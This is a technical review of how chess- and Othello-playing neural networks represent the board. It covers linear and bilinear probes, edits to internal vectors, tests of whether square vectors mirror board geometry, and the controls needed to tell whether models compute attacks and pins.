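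The random games, in which a program picked legal moves by chance, also test whether a network has learned how moves change the board or only which positions are common. Walker and Lyons trained only on human games. The largest model of each of their four architectures got at least 99.95% of positions right in human games and between 96.6% and 99.0% in random games cut to the same lengths. Familiarity therefore helped a little, but the models still got most unfamiliar positions right.

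The 16-layer Chess-GPT model won 69.6% of its games against a weak setting of the Stockfish engine from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% after 20 random opening moves. When Karvonen added a direction associated with strong players to the model's internal vectors, the win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%. Much of the drop may therefore have come from imitating the weak players associated with such openings rather than losing track of the pieces.

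### The steps from moves to a board

When a game record gives start and end squares, a simple procedure finds what stands on a square:

1. Find the latest move that names the square.
2. If there is none, the square holds whatever it held at the start of the game.
3. If that move started on the square, the square is now empty.
4. If it ended there, the square holds the piece that moved. To identify the piece, apply the same procedure to the square it came from, as the board stood just before the move.

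Castling, en passant and promotion need extra rules. Castling, for example, also moves a rook whose squares the notation leaves out.

An attention head could in principle find the latest mention of a square, however far back it is. When Toshniwal and colleagues restricted attention to the last 50 tokens, the share of predicted destinations that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0% in the model trained on 50,000 games.

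Step 4 is harder for a transformer because tracing a knight that has moved ten times means following a chain of ten moves, and a transformer has only as many rounds of attention as it has layers. But it can take shortcuts, since a move from g1 to f3 must be a knight's, whatever came before, and a move from f1 to b5 must be a bishop's or a queen's.

Walker and Lyons's results fit this account. Their transformers with one, two and four layers got 26.7%, 74.4% and 99.9% of positions right in human games, though the deeper ones were also wider, so the extra layers may not explain all of the improvement. Recurrent networks the same size as the two-layer transformer got 96.6% to 99.1% right. These networks update a stored state after each move, so they don't need to trace chains backwards.

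Chess-GPT has a different problem because its game records, in a format called PGN, usually omit the starting square. A blocker can show which piece moved, as the pin did for "Ne2". Suppose White has rooks on a1 and f1, a knight on b1, and nothing on d1 or e1. The move "Rd1" must be by the f1 rook, because the knight blocks the other one. If b1 and c1 were both empty, the notation would need an extra letter to show which rook moved. To empty the right square on its internal board, the model must use the blocker or some substitute, such as the tendency for rooks on f1 to move to d1 more often.

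In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei (2025) examined a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN records and proposed an algorithm by which it computes the board. A probe can find the layer where the board becomes readable, but not the operations that produced it. The part of any such algorithm that matters most for the board's geometry is how it recovers the missing starting square. If it uses habits like the one about rooks, an accurate board would be little evidence that the model tracks blockers. If it checks which pieces have a clear path, the model already uses relations between pieces while it works out where they stand.

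### Editing the internal board

In 5,000 positions, Karvonen used the kind of edit that had erased the c2 pawn to remove the piece the model was about to move. After each edit, he sampled five moves from the model and checked them against both the real board and a board without that piece.

| Model | Legal on the real board (%) | Legal with the piece removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9 | 40.5 |
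| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

After the edit, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the board without the erased piece, up from 40.5%, while 85.4% were legal on the real board. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone. Karvonen attributes the difference to moves into occupied squares, such as a queen on d3 going to c2 after the edit has erased the pawn there. If the edit merely suppressed moves by the erased piece, the model's moves would be just as legal on the real board. Removing one piece from the internal board thus changes where other pieces can go, as we would expect if the model computes moves from the contents of the squares.

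Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on a model they had trained on 94 million games in start-and-end notation. They measured the total probability the model gave to next tokens that fit a legal move. Before any edit, this was 0.997 for the real board and 0.41 for a board without the chosen piece. Subtracting the probe's direction raised the second figure to 0.888, averaged over nearly 500,000 edits. A random vector of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the edit's direction mattered, not just its size.

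In one example, White plays e2e4, Black replies d7d5, and the model gives 75.8% of its probability to taking the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues moved two black pawns at once by adding the directions for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracting those for black pawns on d5 and e7. On the edited board, White's e4 pawn has nothing to capture, and the pawn on e5 blocks its advance. The model gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2. That is legal, though after the real moves e2e4 e7e5 most players would bring out the knight on g1. The edit seems to have made the model account for the blocking pawn without making it behave as it would if Black had really played e7e5.

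The edits have other limits too:

- An average of 11% of the probability still went to illegal moves, and the success of an edit depended on the square. Edits to a black bishop worked much less well on b7 than on b6, even though b7 was far more common in the sample.
- Strength mattered. Much weaker edits had little effect, and much stronger ones made the model output nonsense.
- Adding the model's own vector from six tokens later in the same game didn't move it cleanly to the later position. Legal moves got 0.550 of the probability on the original board and 0.620 on the later one.
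- Directions from sparse autoencoders barely improved on the unedited 0.41.

Davis and colleagues also found that different move orders leading to the same board produce similar internal vectors, especially in deeper layers. In the first layers, the average similarity for matching boards was about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations above that of random pairs, and in some of the deepest it was more than 5 above. This suggests that the model builds a representation of the position that doesn't depend on how the game got there, which is necessary for an edit to work at different points in a game. But move orders that reach the same board usually contain many of the same moves, so a stricter baseline would be pairs of games that share just as many moves but end in different positions.

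### What legal moves imply about blockers and pins

The post on Chess-GPT states that the model learns rules including check and pinned pieces. The blogger Prince objects to the post's evidence for check because PGN marks every check with a plus sign. The model could therefore learn that certain moves become illegal after a "+" without working out which piece attacks the king. To remove this shortcut, Prince fine-tuned the model on games without the signs.

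Davis and colleagues' model didn't have that shortcut, because start-and-end notation doesn't mark checks. Its preferred moves were still legal 99.9% of the time, and most of its errors came right after pawn promotions, which are rare in the training data. Checks are too common for a model to reach that score while ignoring them, so it must work out from the moves, at least in most cases, when the king is under attack.

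The evidence that these models track pins is weaker. A model that ignored pins would make an illegal move only when it chose to move a pinned piece off the line of the pin. Players would seldom want to make such a move, so a model could score well overall even if it often failed to account for pins. A better test would select positions where a pin makes the most attractive move illegal, then compare the model's moves there with its moves in near-identical positions where a pawn blocks the pin.

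Even a perfect score on that test would not show where the model computes the relation or in what form. The model might store "this knight is pinned" in the residual stream before it compares moves. It could also check each candidate move separately and never store the pin, or rely on many narrow rules, such as one against moving a knight from c6 when a bishop stands on b5, the king on e8 and nothing on d7. All three methods would give the same legal moves, and the 13-way probes would decode the same board, because their labels cover only what stands on each square.

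## Whether square vectors mirror the board

A probe can read the board perfectly even if its directions for different squares are unrelated. For example, its direction for "my knight on e4" could be no more similar to the one for "my knight on e5" than to the one for "my knight on a8". To find out whether a model's vectors reflect the layout of the board, researchers have to compare the vectors and check whether squares that are close or connected on the board have similar vectors.

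Researchers can compare different square vectors depending on the model. An absolute encoding supplies a static vector for each square. A square-token model also has contextual vectors, which researchers can average over many positions. A move-token model such as Chess-GPT has neither, so researchers have to get square vectors from a probe.

### Measuring similarity

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

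cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The threshold for a high value depends on how many entries the vectors have. Random vectors with d entries have cosines of typical size 1/√d, which is about 0.14 for 52 entries and 0.45 for 5. With 5 entries, about one random pair in eight has a cosine above 0.7 or below −0.7. Anything that all the vectors have in common also raises every cosine, so researchers often subtract the average vector first.

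A nearest-neighbour test lists the squares whose vectors are most similar to a given square's vector and counts how many are adjacent to it on the board. A corner square has 3 adjacent squares, an edge square has 5 and any other square has 8. If each square's list is as long as its number of adjacent squares, about 11% of the entries would be correct with random vectors.

Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the square vectors in two dimensions. It subtracts the average vector v̄ from each vector, then finds the direction w₁ along which the vectors vary most and the direction w₂, at right angles to w₁, along which they vary most. Each square's vector v becomes a point with coordinates w₁ · (v − v̄) and w₂ · (v − v̄).

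The fourth method correlates distances between vectors with distances on the board, over all 2,016 pairs of squares:

r = corr(1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), D(i, j))

D can be the number of king moves between two squares, the number of knight moves, or any other distance. Every square belongs to 63 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the usual formulas overstate the correlation's significance. It is safer to shuffle the square labels many times and count how often the resulting correlation is at least as high.

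Plots of the square vectors are the easiest evidence to misread. If a plot's two components account for 20% of the variation, it leaves out the other 80%, and two points that touch in the plot may be far apart in the full space. Colouring the points by rank also makes readers more likely to see rows. Even a real grid might come from the data or the method instead of the model, because neighbouring squares often have similar contents. Each plot therefore needs a control plot, made by the same procedure but without the model.

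Numerical similarity scores also need to be compared with a random baseline. *MetaOthello* (2026) compares probe directions for standard Othello with those for variants of the game, using Procrustes alignment, which rotates one set to match the other as closely as possible. After this rotation, even random matrices reach a similarity of about 0.68, so a score of 0.68 would not be evidence of similarity. For one variant, the probes scored about 0.67 before the rotation and over 0.90 after it in most layers, well above chance. Rotating square vectors to fit a drawing of the board can inflate the score in the same way.

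### Early embeddings of pieces and moves

The first chess embeddings were static, and most of them represented pieces or moves. In *Chess2vec*, Kapicioglu, Iqbal and colleagues (2020) had the Stockfish engine play itself and counted 881,779 moves by White. They made a table with a row for each of White's 16 pieces and a column for each of the 4,096 pairs of start and end squares, then applied PCA. Pieces of the same type got similar vectors, although the table didn't include piece types. The third component separated the bishop that moves on light squares from the one that moves on dark squares. Each piece has a single vector based on where it tends to go, so a rook's vector is the same whether or not something blocks it.

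Later work borrowed methods from language processing. *You shall know a piece by the company it keeps* (Orekhov, 2024) applied one of these, word2vec, to chess games by treating the records of moves as text. Word2vec then gives similar vectors to moves that tend to appear near the same other moves.

In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) applied a similar method, GloVe, to games played by human experts. Each distinct move was a single token, so GloVe had no access to the square name within "Qf7+". Even so, all seven nearest neighbours of Qf7+ were non-capturing queen checks on squares near f7. The neighbours of Bxb5, a bishop capture on b5, were moves to b5, mostly captures. For a pawn capture on d8 with promotion to a queen, all seven neighbours were captures, and five were also promotions.

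GloVe can produce such neighbours from a table of counts. It fits two vectors and two constants for each token so that

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ is how often move j appears near move i. Bishop and pawn captures on b5 both tend to follow the arrival of an enemy piece there, and similar recaptures may come next. Their rows in the table are therefore alike, and so are their vectors. Queen checks around f7 likewise share the king moves that answer them. The geometry of the board shapes which moves occur together, and the counts pass some of it on to the vectors, without anything in the method keeping track of a position.

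Rabii and Cook (2021), in *Revealing Game Dynamics via Word Embeddings of Gameplay Data*, came closer to vectors for squares by training word2vec on 250,000 Lichess games, rewritten so that each rank and file had its own token. Files on the two sides of the board had strongly positive or negative similarities, which they relate to the mirrored starting position. The files on the king's side were also more similar to the token for checkmate, probably because players usually castle there. So the vector for a file reflects what tends to happen on it as well as where it lies. However, the vectors had only five entries, and vectors that short often have strong similarities by chance.

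### A factorised probe for Othello

The best-controlled measurement of square vectors comes from Othello. OthelloGPT is an 8-layer transformer trained on 20 million Othello games, each given as a list of the squares where the players placed their discs. Like Chess-GPT, it never receives the board. Ordinary linear probes need 192 directions to read its internal board, three for each of the 64 squares: one for empty, one for a disc of the player to move, and one for an opponent's disc.

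Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these 192 directions are built from shared parts. Their probe has a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label (they call the labels colours), and reads the board in two steps:

1. A learned linear map M turns the model's internal vector h into a table of numbers, the binding matrix: B = M(h).
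2. The score for label c on square s is r_sᵀ B f_c. The label with the highest score is the probe's answer for that square.

The idea behind the binding matrix is that a board can be a sum of products, one for each square:

B = Σ_s r_s f_{y(s)}ᵀ

Here y(s) is the label of square s. The product r fᵀ is a table of every entry of r multiplied by every entry of f. If all square vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, multiplying B by r_s would cancel the other 63 terms and leave only the label vector for square s. B changes from board to board, but the square vectors and label vectors stay the same.

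This probe used 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each label, and it read OthelloGPT's board from layer 7 with 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, while the ordinary probes have 98,304. When Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probes to about the same size with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that doesn't use the division into squares and labels, accuracy fell to 85%. That division therefore captures something that general compression misses.

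About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours represented adjacent squares on the board, compared with the 11% expected by chance. Most of the rest represented squares that shared a row, column or diagonal with the original square. With random vectors, nearly two-thirds of the nearest neighbours would share none of these.

For a measure that covers all pairs, they grouped the pairs by row gap Δi and column gap Δj and took the average cosine in each group:

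GapSim(Δi, Δj) = average of cos(r_s, r_t) over pairs with those gaps

They used this average to predict each pair's cosine. R² is the share of the variation in the cosines that the predictions explain. They applied the same procedure to two controls. One used boards from real games but replaced OthelloGPT's vectors with a random code, in which each combination of square and label got a random vector and the code for a board was the sum of its 64 vectors. The other used boards on which every square had an independent random label. The probe for each control identified the square labels with 99% accuracy.

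| Probe | R² |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's vectors | 0.54 |
| Random code, boards from real games | 0.24 |
| Boards with random labels | 0.03 |

We would expect an R² of 0.03 even if the gaps had no effect. There are 63 possible combinations of gaps, and fitting an average for each one to 2,016 numbers unrelated to the gaps would explain about 62/2,015 ≈ 0.03 of their variation.

The R² of 0.24 is more informative because it shows that a probe can produce some board geometry even when the vectors it reads contain none. This probably happens because 64 square vectors with 52 entries each can't all be at right angles, so information about one square leaks into the scores for others. The leak does the least harm between squares that usually have the same label, which in real games are often neighbours. OthelloGPT's R² is more than twice as high, so its internal vectors seem to add geometry beyond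 what the probe and the games produce together.

### Limits of the Othello result

Lee and colleagues edited OthelloGPT's internal board by swapping one label vector for another, and the predicted moves then matched the edited board almost perfectly. Edits with the ordinary probe directions worked just as well, so this doesn't show that the model uses the geometry. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT represents the board in this form or that its computations use separate square vectors.

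The square vectors also depend on how many dimensions the probe has. In a version with separate vectors for rows and columns, Lee and colleagues gave each of the 8 row vectors 8 dimensions. The row vectors were almost at right angles to each other, so adjacent rows were no more similar than rows on opposite edges of the board. This probe decoded the board equally well. Measuring the geometry therefore required a probe with too few dimensions to give every square an independent direction.

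Even a small probe has many equivalent solutions, as Lee and colleagues point out. If we stretch all the square vectors along one axis and shrink the binding matrix along the same axis, every score stays the same but the cosines change. The controls had the same freedom, so this freedom doesn't by itself explain the gap between 0.54 and 0.24. But Lee and colleagues give a single R² for each probe. Repeating the training from different starting values would show how much these figures vary.

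R² also doesn't show which squares have similar vectors. It could be high even if only squares a knight's move apart had similar vectors, because all these pairs have gaps of 1 and 2. The average cosines do show which squares are similar, and in OthelloGPT they were highest for nearby squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

That pattern suits the rules of Othello. A player places a disc so that an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's discs, and the opposing discs in that line change colour. Every legal move is therefore next to an opposing disc, and discs change colour only along rows, columns and diagonals. Discs never leave their squares.

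Chess connects squares differently from Othello, because knights and bishops link squares that don't touch. Monroe argues that straight-line distance doesn't describe how a chessboard is connected, since information from a bishop's diagonals may matter more to its square than information from nearby squares. A chess model might still give neighbouring squares similar vectors, because kings and pawns move to adjacent squares and pawn chains occupy them, but we can't infer this from OthelloGPT.

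### The same test for chess

Nobody appears to have published a chess version of this test, but it would be straightforward to run on Chess-GPT. It would use 13 label vectors, one for each label in Karvonen's probes, instead of the three used for Othello. The probe might need up to 12 numbers for each vector, compared with 2 for Othello.

The test would then have to distinguish between several kinds of distance. King distance and straight-line distance rise together over most of the board, and knight distance also tends to rise with both, so a simple correlation could be high for all three. Pairs of squares two king moves apart separate them better, because exactly half of the 336 such pairs are a knight's move apart.

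| Type of pair | Example | Number of pairs | Straight line | King | Rook | Bishop | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares along a rank or file | e4, e6 | 96 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A knight's move | e4, f6 | 168 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 | impossible | 1 |
| Two squares along a diagonal | e4, g6 | 72 | 2.8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If the vectors followed king distance, knight pairs, diagonal pairs and pairs on the same rank or file would all be equally similar. Knight distance predicts the highest cosines for knight pairs, and bishop distance predicts them for diagonal pairs. Straight-line and rook distance both predict them for pairs on a rank or file. Distinguishing these two distances would require squares farther apart on a line, such as a1 and a8, which are seven squares apart but only one rook move.

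Over all 2,016 pairs, a researcher could regress the cosines on several distances at once and measure how much R² falls when each is left out. Bishop distance would have to be categorical, because a bishop needs one move for 280 pairs and two for 712, and cannot travel between the squares in the other 1,024. Square colour should be a separate predictor, because otherwise a model that only distinguished light squares from dark ones could seem to encode the moves of both bishops, which stay on one colour, and knights, which change colour with every move.

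The random-code control would be at least as important in chess as in Othello, because a probe could give squares similar vectors simply for often holding the same pieces. For example, a1 and h1 both start with a white rook, and a2 to h2 all start with white pawns. Averages of a Leela network's contextual vectors would have the same problem, and the right comparison would be each square's average occupancy. Even if Leela's vectors showed no geometry, the network could still encode it, since GAB can keep it in the attention bias.

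### The vector of a single king

Contextual vectors, unlike static ones, could be similar for two squares because of what is happening in the position. For example, two kings in check from a queen might have similar vectors even if one is on g1 and the other on c8.

Some hints come from an informal analysis of a small, unnamed transformer that predicts moves from positions. The analysis covers the king's vector, a list of 128 numbers, after the last layer. In the positions with the most extreme values on the vector's principal component, a queen or rook was checking the king. Individual entries also seemed to correspond to particular situations. The highest values of the first entry came mostly from queen checks along a diagonal from the upper left. High values of another entry coincided with a knight check, and low values with a knight that might give check on its next move. Other patterns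 involved the king's location, such as a king sheltered on h2.

If these descriptions are right, the king's vector encodes the king's relations to other pieces as well as its square. But the evidence is weak. It comes from looking at the positions with the most extreme values, which can make an entry seem more specific than it is, and the patterns did not hold in all of those positions. A king in check must often move, so the vector might encode that the king is about to move rather than that it is under attack.

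Shrinking the king's vector to a tenth of its normal size usually cut the probability of a king move from over 10% to under 1%, which supports a link between the vector and king moves. The probability stayed higher when the king was the only piece left, when it was in check and had to move, and in many positions where castling was natural. Castling also moves a rook, and the rook's unchanged vector may account for the remaining probability in those positions. These results don't distinguish information about attacks on the king from information about where it should go.

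### Vectors for whole positions

Some models compress the entire board into one vector. Hull's *Beyond Evaluation* describes ChessLM, a 6-layer transformer with a token for each square. The model learned to fill in hidden pieces and to estimate how many half-moves separate two positions from the same game. It produces a vector of 256 numbers for each position, and Hull used cosine similarity to search a million positions for the nearest neighbours of a few examples.

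The neighbours tended to share features such as castled kings, advanced pawns and similar amounts of material, but they often differed in who was winning. For one opening position, Stockfish put White ahead by 2.12 pawns. The three nearest positions scored +1.83, +1.05 and −1.01, and in the last of these Black had captured a knight. For a middlegame position with a score of −1.91, the neighbours scored +0.54, −4.90 and −1.76. The model can thus represent positions similarly even when a capture or a threat has changed the outcome. Hull judged the neighbours by eye and had no control based on raw occupancy.

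*REPAIR* (Koller, Fürnkranz and Bertram, 2026) includes such a comparison. Its encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the board, and it turns each position in a game into a vector. Training hides many of these vectors, and a one-layer transformer has to restore them from the rest of the game. Attention therefore connects moments in a game, not squares on a board.

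Koller and colleagues sorted the vectors into seven clusters, which matched phases of the game: openings, middlegames before and after castling, castling by White, castling by Black, the transition to the endgame, and endgames. In two-dimensional plots of the vectors, openings and three types of puzzle also formed clearer groups than in plots of the raw board input. The puzzle types were advanced pawns, queen endgames and back-rank mates, in which a queen or rook mates a king on its own first rank.

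The comparison with the raw board suggests that the encoder has reorganised the information, but a model could form most of these groups without encoding relations between pieces. The number of pieces largely determines the phase of a game, and the squares of the king and rook usually show whether a player has castled. A back-rank mate depends on an attack along a rank, but many such puzzles probably have a castled king behind unmoved pawns, which a model could recognise just from which piece is on each square. The pictures of the openings and puzzles also come from t-SNE, which tries to keep close points together but can distort larger distances.

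The training task may not require much knowledge of relations either. With 80% of the positions hidden, the model restored 93.7% of squares correctly. Copying the nearest visible position would get about 91% right, because that position would be about 2.8 half-moves away on average and a half-move usually changes two squares. Koller and colleagues compare their model only with guessing that every square is empty, which they say would be 50% accurate.

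Adding a single pawn would test these whole-position vectors more directly. In the six-piece position from the start, a white pawn on e4 blocks the rook's attack on the knight, but it would block no attack if the rook stood on a1. Both cases add the same pawn to the same square, so a vector that only summed the pieces on their squares would change in the same way. If over many such pairs the vector changed differently when the pawn blocked an attack, the model would be combining information about several squares. A probe trained on attack labels could then show whether the difference reflects the attack itself.

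## Probing for attacks, defences and pins

Attacks, defences and pins all follow from where the pieces stand, which makes them hard to test for. Karvonen's probes read 99.6% of squares correctly from the larger Chess-GPT model. An ordinary chess program could then use the resulting board to check whether a rook on e1 pins a knight on e5 to a king on e8. The answer depends on the eight squares of the e-file. If errors on different squares were independent, all eight would be right about 97% of the time (0.996⁸ ≈ 0.97). Together, the probes and the program would detect pins very accurately, even if Chess-GPT did not compute them.

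A powerful probe has the same problem, because a neural network with several layers could learn to do the program's part of the work. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that no layer can add information about the position that the input lacks, just as reversibly scrambling an image's pixels neither adds nor removes information. A layer can only make a fact easier to extract, which is why researchers prefer simple probes.

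### Probes for one square and for a pair

A linear probe on one vector tests for a fact about one square, such as "a white rook attacks the piece on this square":

scoreⱼ = w · hⱼ + b

Here hⱼ is the vector for square j in the layer under study, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The probe's output is yes if the score is above 0. A researcher can train separate weights for each square or one set for all 64. Success with one set would mean more, because the model would have to mark attacked pieces the same way on every square.

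This probe can't identify the attacker. A bilinear probe can, because it takes the vectors of both squares:

scoreᵢⱼ = hᵢᵀ W hⱼ

The matrix W has a learned weight for every pair of entries, one from each vector. If the vectors have 1,024 entries, W has over a million weights, so the probe needs much more data than a linear one unless W is restricted. When hᵢ is the vector for a given rook, Wᵀhᵢ is a list of weights for a linear probe on hⱼ. Each attacker therefore has its own dividing plane, with the pieces it attacks on one side and all others on the other.

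*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses one such matrix for each relation between words and a softmax to pick the most likely relation. This would work for "attacks", "defends" and "neither", since a piece can't both attack and defend the same piece. Pins would need a separate yes-or-no probe, because a rook also attacks the piece it pins.

Other two-vector probes suit other relations:

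- Distance is the same in both directions. The structural probe, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, learns a matrix B such that ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² approximates the number of steps between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree. For chess, king moves could replace these steps. Attack doesn't fit this form, because a rook can attack a knight that doesn't attack it back.
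- A fixed offset, hᵢ + v ≈ hⱼ, is simpler still. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compares it with a bilinear probe on facts about families in language models. An offset is a poor model of attack, because a rook that attacks both a knight and a bishop would require the two to have nearly the same vector.

Lee and colleagues' Othello probe is also bilinear, but it multiplies a square's vector by the vector for a disc colour, so it tests what occupies the square.

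A bilinear probe is also limited in what it can compute by itself. Suppose every vector were just the sum of a part for the piece and a part for the square. With a black knight on e5 as the target, the score would be one number for the attacking piece plus another for its square. A white rook on e1 attacks e5, and so does a white knight on f3. If the two pieces swap squares, neither attacks e5. The two scores have the same total before and after the swap, so no matrix W can score both attacks above both non-attacks. A single pair probe that worked for both rooks and knights would therefore show that the layer had already combined each piece with its square in a more complex way than addition.

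The bilinear score has the same form as the attention score before any position bias. An attention head could therefore compute the probe's score directly if W can be factored into query and key matrices of the head's size.

### When a linear probe is informative

A linear probe's success means little if the same rule would work on raw occupancy. Take the statement "the white rook on a1 attacks the black knight on a3". It requires a white rook on a1, a black knight on a3 and nothing on a2. A weighted sum can check all three conditions at once:

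score = (white rook on a1) + (black knight on a3) − (any piece on a2)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The score is 2 when the rook attacks the knight and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 always gives the right answer. The same method works for a particular pin, such as a rook on e1 pinning a knight on e5 to a king on e8. We add 1 for each of the three pieces in place and subtract 1 for each piece on e2, e3, e4, e6 or e7, so the score is 3 only when this pin is on the board.

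The label "some white rook attacks a3" is different. Keep the black knight on a3 and consider four positions with these additional pieces:

| Position | White rooks | Black pawns | Does a white rook attack a3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | b3 | yes |
| B | c3 | a2 | yes |
| C | a1, c3 | a2, b3 | no |
| D | none | none | no |

In C, the pawn on a2 blocks one rook and the pawn on b3 blocks the other. A and B together have the same square contents as C and D, so no weighted sum of occupancy can separate the two pairs, as with the four positions around e5 earlier. A linear probe that classifies all four correctly from a model's vectors must use something the model has computed.

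Partial success is harder to interpret. The rule "answer yes if there is a rook on a1 or c3" needs only occupancy and is right in A, B and D, which is 75%. So even on positions built to defeat a linear rule, an accuracy of 75% can be no better than the baseline. A least-squares fit would explain none of the variation in the labels of these four positions, because the average occupancy is the same for both answers. The same baseline can therefore look quite different depending on whether researchers report accuracy or explained variation.

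Occupancy is more predictive in positions from real games, where some arrangements of pieces recur. A rook on a1 usually has its own pawn on a2, and a bishop on b5 often pins a knight on c6 to a king on e8. A linear rule can learn these patterns and predict "some knight is pinned" well without combining the squares correctly in unusual positions.

In a square-token model, even probing for whether the particular rook on a1 attacks the knight on a3 can be informative, because the input vector for a3 normally describes only that square. If a probe can later read the attack from the a3 vector alone, information about a1 and a2 must have reached it. The relevant baseline is a probe on the a3 input vector, since the whole board already determines the answer.

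### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | What researchers do | What a clear gap rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Bitboard baseline | Train the same probe on raw occupancy | The relation was already linearly readable from the input |
| Untrained model | Probe the same network with random weights | Any mixing of the input would have made the relation readable |
| Random labels | Replace the true labels with random ones | The score comes from memorised positions or a faulty test |
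| Blocker pairs | Test on positions that differ only in a blocker | The probe merely detects pieces on a shared line |
| One vector withheld | Train a pair probe without the attacker's vector | The probe ignores which piece is attacking |

The bitboard baseline can use the 12 piece entries per square that Monroe and colleagues describe, which makes 768 numbers for the whole board. A linear probe on a later layer usually gets more numbers than this, which gives it more ways to fit the labels. This is one reason to use an untrained network as a control. It computes thousands of arbitrary nonlinear combinations of the input, and some may happen to help detect a clear line. If a probe on the trained model does no better than one on the untrained network, training has not made the relation easier to read.

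Training a probe on random labels helps check the test itself. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe can generally fit any labels on up to 1,025 positions, so high accuracy on the training positions isn't evidence that the vectors encode the labels. On new positions, a probe trained on random labels should score no better than chance. A higher score means the test is flawed, for example because the training and test sets share identical positions. This check doesn't show whether the true labels represent what the researcher thinks they do.

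Blocker pairs do check this. In the six-piece position, a pawn on e4 blocks the rook's attack on the knight. A probe that detects only that the rook and knight share a file gives the same answer with and without the pawn. But a probe that associates any extra pawn with "no attack" would pass this test, so the comparison should also include a position with the pawn on f4, which has the same material but leaves the file open.

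Changing one relation often changes others. McGrath and colleagues point out that if a player's queen is pinned to the king, moving it away to end the attack on it puts the king in check. Placing a blocker between the attacker and the queen avoids the check but adds or moves a piece. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many pairs of positions with different side effects. *Fork around and find out part 2*, a blog post on Maia-3, uses a related control for forks, in which one piece attacks two others. The control moves the enemy king away, so that a knight move that had forked the king and queen attacks only the queen.

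Withholding one of the two vectors is an important control for pair probes, because the other vector may already give the answer. If a black knight is under attack and White has only one rook, the knight's vector may encode that a rook attacks it, and the probe then doesn't need the rook's vector. If White has two rooks and only one attacks the knight, the probe needs both vectors to tell which one it is. The language study of family facts has a comparable baseline. A probe that recognises the family and the relation but ignores the person asked about can only guess among three candidates, so it is right a third of the time.

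### Relations in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues applied several of these controls in an early large-scale study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network is convolutional. In each of its 20 blocks, small filters combine information from neighbouring squares, and the output is 256 numbers for each square, or 16,384 for the board. The researchers trained linear probes on all 16,384 numbers at once.

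They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of the Stockfish engine, and the team wrote 116 more. The longer 2021 version of the work lists their definitions. Several of them are relations:

| Concept | Definition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned pawn | The player has a pawn pinned to the king | Pin |
| Knight fork | An unpinned knight attacks two of the opponent's more valuable pieces | Attack and pin |
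| Queen capture | The player can capture the opponent's queen | Attack |
| Attacked king squares | Number of squares around the enemy king that the player attacks | Coverage |
| Protected passed pawn | One of the player's pawns protects another that no enemy pawn can stop | Defence |
| Number of pieces | How many pieces the player has | Occupancy |
| Bishop pair | The player has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop | Occupancy |

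The team took positions from 100,000 games, removed duplicates, and used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they chose equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. A score of 0.8 means 90% accuracy. They trained the probes with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, to keep the probes from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

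The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), plots each concept's score for every layer and for many stages of training. The plots include two of the controls, the raw input (layer 0) and a network with random weights (training step 0). Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere. For many concepts, including check, queen captures, checkmate threats and pinned pawns, scores were low for both the input and the random network and stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose quickly from layer to layer at first and levelled off, typically after layer 10. AlphaZero trained on no human games, so it can't have learned these concepts by imitating human moves.

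The gradual rise over the first layers results partly from the network's design. Each filter covers 3 × 3 squares, so information moves at most one square per filtering step. A block has two such steps, so information needs about four blocks to cross the board. According to the 2021 version, an early layer can reveal a capture by a nearby piece but not yet one by a distant piece. In a transformer, every square can attend to every other from the first layer, so the same rise would need a different explanation.

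The probes show whether a pinned pawn exists, but their labels don't identify the pawn or the piece that pins it. AlphaZero might store this information at the pawn's own square or spread it over the board. A whole-board probe succeeds either way, while a probe on one square's vector could fail.

Their low scores are ambiguous too. The network might mark the square of every queen that a player can capture, but a probe with few nonzero weights might cover only the squares where this happens often and miss queens elsewhere. Scores for Stockfish's overall assessment of threats peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply in the fully trained network. The later layers may have discarded this information after using it or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the score for threats of immediate checkmate rose throughout the network.

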